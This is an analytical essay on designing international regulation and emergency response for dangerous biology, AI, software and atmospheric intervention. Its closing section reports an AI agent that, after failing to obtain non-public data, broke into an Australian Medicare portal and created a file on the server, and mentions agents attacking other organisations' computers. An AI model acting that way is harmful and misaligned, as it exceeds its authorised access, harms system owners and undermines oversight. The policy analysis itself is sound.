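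The regimes described above suggest that help and punishment suit different offenders. The United States was late destroying its chemical stockpile and needed time. North Korea and Assad's Syria broke the rules deliberately, and technical assistance would not have changed their minds. Many failures to carry out Resolution 1540 probably call for help, since few governments want terrorists to have biological weapons. But persuasion alone can be very weak. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from poorer countries, four years after its adoption. Most of the officials and experts interviewed in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy.

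### What the successes had in common

The successful regimes mostly controlled things that outsiders could measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count chemical shells, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air hundreds of kilometres from a factory. Being able to detect a breach was not enough to stop it, as North Korea shows, but regimes could not enforce their rules without it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and there is no obvious quantity for them to measure.

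The Montreal Protocol and the FATF also had penalties that took effect without the agreement of every great power. For example, a bank can refuse a risky customer without the Security Council's approval. Both regimes began with fairly few countries that dominated the relevant markets (24 for the protocol and 16 for the FATF), then made it expensive for others to stay out. Poirier and Hoffman found hints that treaties negotiated in smaller groups work better, perhaps because negotiators in larger groups weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. A small group of countries could not protect itself from a contagious virus if the rest of the world stayed out, so it would need a similar way to bring other countries in.

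Successful regimes also offered countries something in return for complying. Poor countries received money to replace CFCs, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Negotiators on biological weapons are still arguing about a similar exchange.

None of this guarantees control over small actors. The regimes can induce a government to pass laws, train inspectors and lock up dangerous materials, which hinders a cult or a smuggler. This helps a good deal where the law has a gap, as in Japan in 1994 or Malaysia in 2003. It helps less when a small actor breaks the law in secret, and not at all when its dangerous work is legal. Apart from the Montreal Protocol, the six regimes deal mainly with weapons and crime. They were not designed for people who take risks for private gain.

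International bodies are also slow. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list, and scientists took about six years to report the new CFC-11 emissions. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a virus like Omicron can spread around the world in weeks.

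## What would an international regulator need to be able to do?

An international regulator of dangerous technology would need seven powers. It would have to decide which acts to forbid and which to license, control access to scarce materials and equipment, monitor activity from a distance, inspect sites, determine whether somebody has broken the rules, make states act against offenders on their territory, and revise the rules as technology changes.

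Failure at any stage can let a dangerous project go ahead. Suppose each of four successive stages has an 80 per cent chance of success: monitoring detects a prohibited project, inspectors confirm what it is, the regulator's members agree to call it a breach, and the host state stops it. The regulator would stop only 41 per cent of such projects (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect inspectors would raise that only to 51 per cent. North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, survived even though the inspectors had done their job.

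How much a regulator could see also depends on the technology:

| Field | Scarce inputs | What outsiders can observe | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Made-to-order DNA, samples of dangerous pathogens, high-containment laboratories | Orders, large facilities, published papers | A few people working with small samples in an ordinary laboratory |
| AI | Advanced chips, large supplies of electricity | Chip sales, big data centres | People who run or modify a public model on a few machines |
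| Software | Almost none | Network traffic, once an attack has begun | One person writing code |
| Atmospheric intervention | Aircraft that can carry heavy loads into the stratosphere | Flights, and clouds of particles | Releases too small to affect the climate |

Atmospheric intervention is the easiest of these to police, because any operation large enough to have a serious effect is too large to hide. Viruses and computer worms multiply, so an amount too small for inspectors to notice can cause a global disaster. Training a leading AI model takes a data centre that is hard to hide, but running a copy of the finished model takes far less equipment.

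### What to forbid and what to license

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids work on dangerous organisms only if it has no peaceful justification, so it does not stop a virologist who makes a pandemic strain to study it. To prevent accidents, a regulator would need rules that name specific experiments, such as making a bird flu virus spread between mammals, and that apply whether the scientist is malicious, careless or well-meaning. However, experts would have to think of an experiment before they could list it, and a public list would reveal which experiments they feared most.

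A regulator might license some of these experiments if the benefits seemed large enough. It could refuse any project whose expected death toll exceeded a fixed limit, but it would then have to choose between estimates that conflict as widely as those for influenza research.

For AI, a regulator could set the limit on computing power or on what a model can do. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they train a model, so the regulator could require a licence in advance. But a fixed limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years. A test of capability, such as whether a model can carry out an expert-level cyberattack, measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run it until the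 model exists, and by then somebody could steal the model.

Software is harder to regulate by content, because a program that finds security flaws is as useful to the people who repair them as to criminals. A regulator would probably do better to license the AI models that make such programs easy to write, and to decide who may use the most capable ones. For atmospheric intervention, a weight limit would work. A rule that exempted releases under a tonne of sulphur dioxide would not apply to Make Sunsets' balloons, which carry a few grams, but would cover any programme large enough to cool the planet.

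### Screening orders for DNA

Even if a regulator cannot find the people who might cause harm, it can stop them if they need to buy something from a supplier it can find. This works well for advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and hardly at all for software, because a programmer needs only an ordinary computer. In biology, the most promising place for such a check is the market for synthetic DNA. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

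Some of the largest suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to do both. By the industry's estimate, its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. If customers chose suppliers at random, in proportion to capacity, four in five orders would be checked. The checks help against somebody who acts on impulse or has never heard of screening, but a determined buyer can avoid them by seeking out a supplier in the other 20 per cent.

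Partial coverage is more useful if suppliers must report suspicious orders to the authorities as well as refuse them, because a buyer who is only refused can try elsewhere. With 80 per cent coverage, a buyer who does not know which suppliers screen has an 80 per cent chance of being reported on his first order. Raising coverage to 95 per cent would raise that chance to 95 per cent, but it would not stop a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen. A regulator would therefore have to get the last few suppliers to screen and report, or persuade other countries to keep out their products.

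Reports of suspicious DNA orders would be hard to interpret, because many scientists order DNA from dangerous organisms to develop tests and vaccines. Suppose suppliers received a million orders a year, and one in a hundred resembled something dangerous. Officials would have 10,000 reports to investigate, even if only one of those orders came from someone who meant harm. Checking regular customers' identity and work in advance would remove many of the false alarms, but a malicious employee of a respected laboratory would pass the check.

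Legal duties to screen orders for synthetic DNA are patchy. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The original framework would not have covered private buyers who took no federal money. US law separately forbids people to possess the most dangerous viruses, or genetic material that can produce them, without registering with the government. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU. When researchers tested compliance, most of the suppliers they approached filled orders that should have raised concern.

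An international rule could require DNA suppliers everywhere to screen orders and allow the regulator to audit them. The rule would also have to cover machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, since their owners do not need to order each sequence from a supplier. The regulator could license sales of these machines and require manufacturers to build in the same checks. These measures would not stop someone who already had access to a pathogen. Bruce Ivins, for example, took the anthrax from his own workplace, if the US Justice Department was right about him.

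### Monitoring and inspection

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, doubts that anyone could monitor AI. He told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification was "practically impossible", because leading developers may keep their work secret, the technology has a great many users, and people can build it into both civilian and military systems. This is a strong argument against policing every use of AI, but a weaker one against monitoring the training of the largest models, because only a few companies make the necessary chips, a regulator could record who buys them, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Once developers publish a model's weights, however, people can run it on machines that no regulator could tell apart from millions of others.

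Biology has a similar division between large sites and small ones. A modest inspectorate could visit the 51 laboratories at the highest biosafety level several times a year. But suppose 10,000 ordinary laboratories could also do some dangerous experiment, and the regulator could afford 500 visits a year. If it chose at random, each laboratory would have a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year. Even if inspectors always recognised cheating when they visited, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain from cheating to deter a laboratory that expected to be caught only by inspection. Inspectors could improve the odds by concentrating on the riskiest sites, but somebody working in a rented garage would not be on their list.

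Inspectors would also need to arrive at short notice, interview staff in private and take samples away for independent testing. Short notice matters more at a laboratory, where staff who had been warned could remove a few tubes from a freezer in minutes, than at a large data centre, where nobody could move thousands of chips overnight.

A regulator can learn about some dangers only if people report them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But a company that expects a fine for every near miss will report fewer of them. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate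 them, and those who report an unintentional breach usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar system could reveal careless practices in laboratories and AI companies, though malicious people would not use it.

### Acting on a breach

A contagious virus or a stolen AI model could spread while officials collected proof. A regulator could therefore have the power to halt a project temporarily on reasonable suspicion. The halt would lapse unless inspectors found firmer evidence within a few weeks. The American directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows both the benefit and the drawback of such a power, because it took effect immediately, before anyone had finished the tests. An international version would need a deadline, a duty to give reasons and someone independent to hear appeals.

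The regulator would usually have to reach individuals through the state where they live, since no international body has its own police. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but only for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and the United States, China and Russia are not members. Several treaties against terrorism offer a better model, because they oblige each member to make certain acts a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on its territory. A similar treaty on dangerous software would have closed the legal gap that protected the man who wrote the ILOVEYOU worm. Such treaties would also have to make some preparations illegal, because a trial held after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm.

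Companies are easier to influence, since they want customers. French president Emmanuel Macron has argued that AI companies should have to accept certain safety principles before they can sell in a country. A group of countries with large markets could apply this rule without the consent of the United States or China, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. The rule would give companies a reason to admit inspectors.

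### Keeping the rules up to date

Treaties change slowly because each country normally has to ratify an amendment. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned such an attack, but its list of chemicals for routine inspection did not include Novichok agents. Members added them in November 2019, 20 months after the attack. Over 20 months, the length of cyber task that AI models can complete would grow almost sixfold if it doubles every eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated.

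Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to bring forward the phase-out of a chemical they already control, and the decision binds every member without a new ratification. An AI or biology regulator could similarly keep its main duties in a treaty and put its thresholds, lists of experiments and testing methods in an annex that a committee could revise every few months. The committee could then impose rules on governments that had not individually accepted them, so governments would probably insist on limits to what it could change.

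### Plans for a regulator since 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report on nuclear energy, published by an American government committee in March 1946, was the first serious plan for a regulator of this kind and one of the most ambitious. It argued that inspectors could never reliably police national nuclear industries, because a government could secretly divert material from a legal plant. It therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous facilities itself. No government would then have a legitimate reason to build an enrichment plant, so inspectors who found one would have proof of a breach.

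Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons before setting up controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

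Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building weapons. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, so giving up the veto would also have weakened the Soviet Union much more than the United States. A better-designed authority might have failed as well, because Stalin was already determined to have a bomb.

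International ownership would suit biology even less. Uranium mines and enrichment plants were few and had few uses, whereas thousands of hospitals, universities and companies use the tools of genetic engineering every day. The inspection agencies that Hughes proposed would suit biology better. To stop small actors, Bostrom relies mainly on preventive policing within each state, which in an extreme case could mean watching everyone.

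*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) examines four possible bodies, most of which would have no power to punish anyone. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced systems, or buy access to them, for countries that lacked their own. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers the computing power and access to models they need. If these jobs are separate, governments might accept a scientific panel long before they would accept inspectors, but they could also easily stop at the panel.

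A detailed draft treaty published in November 2025 would go much further, because it is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until they know how to do it safely. It would forbid using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

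The draft combines these two limits so that a group small enough to avoid registration could not quickly train a forbidden model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 per cent of that in training, so sixteen of them would take roughly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. More efficient training methods would shorten that time, so the draft also restricts research into them. It would do much less about models whose weights are already public. Its supporters concede that it would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous than all of these.

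| Design | What it would control or provide | Who would check | What would follow a breach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Uranium and all dangerous nuclear work | An international authority that ran the facilities | Punishment that no country could veto | The Soviet Union would not go first |
| Hughes (2007) | Dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics | International agencies | Sanctions on states | The UN lacks the power to apply them |
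| Bostrom (2019) | Any technology that could devastate civilisation | States, through much stronger preventive policing | Arrest of individuals; pressure on states | A tyrant could misuse the same powers |
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Scientific advice | Nobody | Nothing | Experts disagree and evidence dates quickly |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Safety standards | The organisation, if members agreed to monitoring | Mostly up to governments | Leading states may stay out |
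| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Access to advanced AI | The collaborative, for its own systems | Loss of access | Sharing may also spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research | Nobody | Nothing | Needs access to companies' models |
| Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Large training runs, chips and some research | International inspectors and members' intelligence services | Escalating measures by member states | The United States and China would have to give up the race |

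### AI diplomacy in 2026

The United Nations already has something close to the first of Ho's institutions. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, during the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The panel gives every country the same evidence and the dialogue lets them discuss it, but neither can inspect companies or issue binding orders.

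On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that would add a body with more power. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

1. Companies should have transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before they release a model, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
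2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should consider founding an international body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Twenty-two political leaders had signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. None of the leaders of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that India and Japan had not signed either, and that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's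 coming presidency of the G20.

The Call is a request for negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it binds nobody, creates no agency and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. The comparison is fair for setting standards and checking compliance, but the nuclear agency can also declare a state in breach and refer it to the Security Council. The signatories of the Call mention only bringing states together to talk. An institution with only the powers in the Call could verify compliance but not enforce it.

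The Security Council discussed the dangers of advanced AI two days later. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, which had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, took the opposite side. The United States and China still made a narrow agreement that month to communicate about AI incidents, so American opposition to a regulator does not rule out all cooperation.

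Finland and Norway held a further meeting online on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested countries are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul, *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). More countries took part than had signed in September, but attending a meeting commits a government to very little.

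On 9 November France published a separate declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the Finnish and Norwegian text, it had the support of AI companies from the start. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting (cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*).

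The Paris declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to its contents, but that such promises had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow up. He is probably right when a promise is expensive for a company to keep. The declaration could still be useful if it produces common testing methods and a public record of risk assessments, because a later regulator would need both.

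Guterres went further on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to hold AI companies to account, as governments do with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. In the same week, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris declaration (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

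A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. A framework of shared tests and incident reports might be possible within a year because it needs no new power over states. Compulsory inspections would almost certainly take longer, and the leading companies are in two countries that have not signed either declaration.

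### Votes, money and secrets

A regulator can't reliably punish a great power if its decisions need the Security Council's approval, because each permanent member can veto action against itself or its allies. But if no member has a veto, the countries with the most to lose may refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. A body outside the Security Council could let its members vote by majority to restrict trade with an offender. The United States or China could still stay out, but members could restrict trade with them in response.

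Equal votes would create another difficulty, because most countries have no leading AI company and could outvote the few that would bear most of the burden. If votes depended on computing power, the United States and China could decide nearly everything, and the billions of people elsewhere who share the risk would have little say. A double majority is a possible compromise. Suppose a regulator had 100 members, ten of which had advanced AI companies, and a new rule needed 51 votes, including six from those ten. Any five of the ten could block a rule together, but no country could do so alone. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a version of this system. A formal vote there passes only with the support of 60 per cent of the members and of donors who provide 60 per cent of the money.

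A regulator also needs money that its most powerful members cannot easily withhold. The United States pays about a quarter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget, which gives it influence over an agency that must sometimes report findings unwelcome to the US government. A levy on the regulated industry would be more secure. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI data centres, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $500 million, roughly as much as the nuclear agency's regular budget. But a regulator funded by fees could become reluctant to shut down the companies that paid them, so governments would have to set the rate in advance and keep the money separate from licensing decisions.

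Inspections can expose secrets, which was one reason the United States objected in 2001 to inspections of biological laboratories. American newspapers had reported in 1999 that US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector at an AI company might see unpublished methods or find a way to steal a model's weights. In biology, a central database of dangerous sequences would attract thieves. Technical safeguards can reduce these risks. Encryption can let a supplier check a DNA order against a database without revealing the order to the database's operator. Inspectors could also examine a model on the company's own computers and take away only the test results. Their approval becomes less reliable, however, as the company restricts more of what they can see.

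Poorer countries have little reason to accept costly rules for technologies that mainly enrich other people. At Bridgetown, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for regional pools of computing power, Xinhua reports. The UN already supports a network of 27 training centres in five regions, and Guterres has suggested a global fund for them, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

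Wider access also gives more people a dangerous capability. Shared computing centres address this fairly well, because a regulator can monitor a few large sites much more easily than thousands of private machines. Similarly, a fund that paid for the screening of DNA orders at small suppliers in poorer countries would help them sell to cautious customers abroad, and would close some of the gaps that a determined buyer could use.

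## What would an international emergency-response body need to be able to do?

Even a good regulator would miss some dangerous projects, and it could not prevent natural epidemics. If 195 states were each 99.9 per cent reliable in any given year, prevention would fail about once every five years. An emergency service that contained nine in ten of those failures would cut the uncontained ones to about one every 50 years. It would not need to know in advance who might cause the harm, because doctors fight an epidemic in much the same way whether it began with a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an infected animal.

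Responding to an emergency requires detecting it, notifying other countries, confirming what is happening, and working out the cause. It also requires declaring an emergency, containing the harm, supplying countermeasures such as vaccines or software patches, and helping people recover. The table shows who can do each of these in an epidemic.

| Step | Who can act now | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
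| Detection | Doctors, laboratories and national health agencies; the World Health Organization (WHO) also scans unofficial reports | Nobody's for public information; the state's for samples and patient records |
| Notification | The affected state, which has a legal duty to report | In practice the state's own, since nobody can force it to report |
| Confirmation | National laboratories, with foreign experts if invited | The affected state's |
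| Attribution | National investigators, or UN experts if somebody alleges an attack | The affected state's, for entry |
| Declaration | The WHO's director-general | Nobody's |
| Containment | National governments; the WHO can only recommend | Each government's |
| Countermeasures | Companies that make them and governments that hold stocks | Theirs |
| Recovery | National governments, development banks and donors | The lenders' and donors' |

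### The cost of delay

If cases double every T days, a delay of t days multiplies them by 2^(t/T). If they double every three days, a 15-day delay multiplies them by 2⁵, or 32, and a 30-day delay by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Suppose an outbreak begins with ten infected people, each of whom has 20 contacts. Health workers who start at once have 200 contacts to trace. If they start after 15 days they have 6,400, and after 30 days more than 200,000, which is too many for most health services.

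Delays at different steps add up. If detection takes six days, and notification, confirmation and declaration take three days each, responders start 15 days late. If the outbreak doubles every three days, saving three days at any step halves the outbreak they face, so it makes sense to begin with the step that is cheapest to speed up. Real outbreaks do not always grow this steadily, because some die out and others slow as people become cautious or immune.

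Acting early also means acting on some false alarms. Suppose that waiting six days for a laboratory result would raise the cost of a real epidemic from $100 million to $400 million. If sending a team immediately costs $1 million and would avoid the extra $300 million, sending it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real epidemic is above 1 in 300. A measure that costs $150 million to avoid the same loss, such as closing the markets in a large city, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 2. A response body should therefore be free to take cheap steps on suspicion alone.

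### Detecting and declaring an epidemic

The WHO, the UN's health agency, runs the closest thing to a global emergency service. Its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, founded in 2000, links several hundred laboratories, universities and aid organisations, and sends their experts to countries that ask for help. WHO staff also look for signs of outbreaks in news reports and online discussions, which is how they heard rumours of SARS before China officially reported it in February 2003. China had not broken international rules by not reporting it sooner, because the rules then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

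WHO members rewrote those rules, the International Health Regulations, in 2005. A state now has 48 hours to assess a worrying event by asking four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread to other countries? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a state about unofficial reports and expect a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments, but it cannot send anyone into the country.

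The WHO director-general can declare an international emergency over the affected state's objections, after hearing from a committee of experts. For COVID-19, the declaration took a month. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned from websites about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They asked China for details the next day and received a reply on 3 January. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. At the virus's early pace, infections would multiply about 140-fold in that month.

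A faster declaration would have helped less than this figure suggests, because a declaration doesn't require anyone to act. An independent panel that reported to WHO members in 2021 thought the director-general could have declared the emergency about a week sooner. But it also called February 2020 a lost month, because even after the declaration, most governments waited to see what would happen.

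Members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes have bound most of them since September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each state must name an authority to coordinate its duties under the regulations. A new committee helps states carry out those duties but cannot punish states that don't. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

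Establishing the cause of an emergency can take much longer than declaring one. A WHO team studying the origin of COVID-19 reached Wuhan only in January 2021, and six months later China rejected the plan for a second round of research. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, as he did in Syria in 2013, but they need the host government's permission to enter. Health workers can isolate patients without knowing where a virus came from, so the other steps need not wait for the investigation. Finding the cause becomes urgent if an attacker might strike again, or if one government might wrongly blame another and retaliate.

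### Supplying vaccines

Once a vaccine exists, the countries that make it can keep it for themselves. India restricted vaccine exports in spring 2021, when the Delta variant was overwhelming its hospitals. India's largest vaccine manufacturer was the main supplier to COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year. Money can also arrive late. The World Bank created a fund in 2017 to pay poor countries quickly in a pandemic, but its strict conditions delayed payment of $196 million until late April 2020.

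The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to settle in advance how vaccines will be shared. The WHO describes it as legally binding, though it will bind only countries that ratify it. Manufacturers that take part would offer the WHO a fifth of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Under the agreement, the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

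Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on this exchange, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The dispute goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 bird flu samples with WHO laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, but it does not cover other diseases.

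According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want to allow anonymous use of pathogens' genetic sequences. Poorer countries reply that nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it developed from those sequences. Registering users would slow research only slightly, but sequences are easy to copy and could still reach companies that had never registered.

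Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators also disagree about which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The members had hoped to finish in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, they promised to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

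### Nuclear accidents

Governments agreed on rules for nuclear emergencies much faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a state to immediately report an accident whose radiation could affect other countries, and to give its time, location and nature. The other lets a state ask the agency and other governments for experts and equipment. Those governments decide what help they can offer, and the state that asked stays in charge on its own territory.

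Early notice matters because radioactive iodine collects in milk and damages the thyroid gland. Half of it decays every eight days, so people can avoid most of the danger if they stop drinking fresh local milk for the first few weeks. Thousands of people who were children near Chernobyl in 1986 later developed thyroid cancer, many because nobody had warned their families in time. The danger from a virus, by contrast, grows while governments wait.

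The duty to notify still relies on the state concerned to comply. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, in amounts that were harmless at that distance. No government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and thought the likely source was Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex. Russia denied it. Other countries could not compel an explanation, and the IAEA had no power to inspect the site without Russian consent.

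### Computer emergency teams

In November 1988 an American student, Robert Morris, released a worm that disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The US government then paid for a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Many governments, companies and universities now have such teams. Hundreds of these teams belong to an international association called FIRST. Members warn one another about attacks, share technical evidence and help repair the damage. They usually cannot order anyone to do anything, so the network relies on trust between specialists who have worked together before.

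Such trust can bring fast cooperation without a treaty. In 2009 the Conficker worm could contact its creators through as many as 50,000 new web addresses a day. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block those addresses in more than 100 countries. This kept the creators from controlling most infected machines, although the worm remained on millions of them.

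No human organisation could respond to the fastest worms in time. Slammer spread in just ten minutes, so only automatic filters or patches that were already installed could have stopped it.

Some governments have made reporting compulsory. EU rules require important companies and public bodies to give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious cyber incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. But such rules mostly apply to the victim, who may not know that anything has happened.

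### The Medicare portal

When an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian website in June 2026, OpenAI was the only organisation with a record that identified the attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

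OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, a review it began after its agents attacked other organisations' computers in July. It emailed a "security vulnerability" notice to a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
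| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach internally | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 9 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 5 |

Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

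The breach did little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling its impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and a government review later found that it had reached no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The delays would have mattered far more if an agent had copied itself or damaged a hospital's systems. Even in the nine days that the news stayed within the Australian government, an infection that doubles every three days would grow eightfold.

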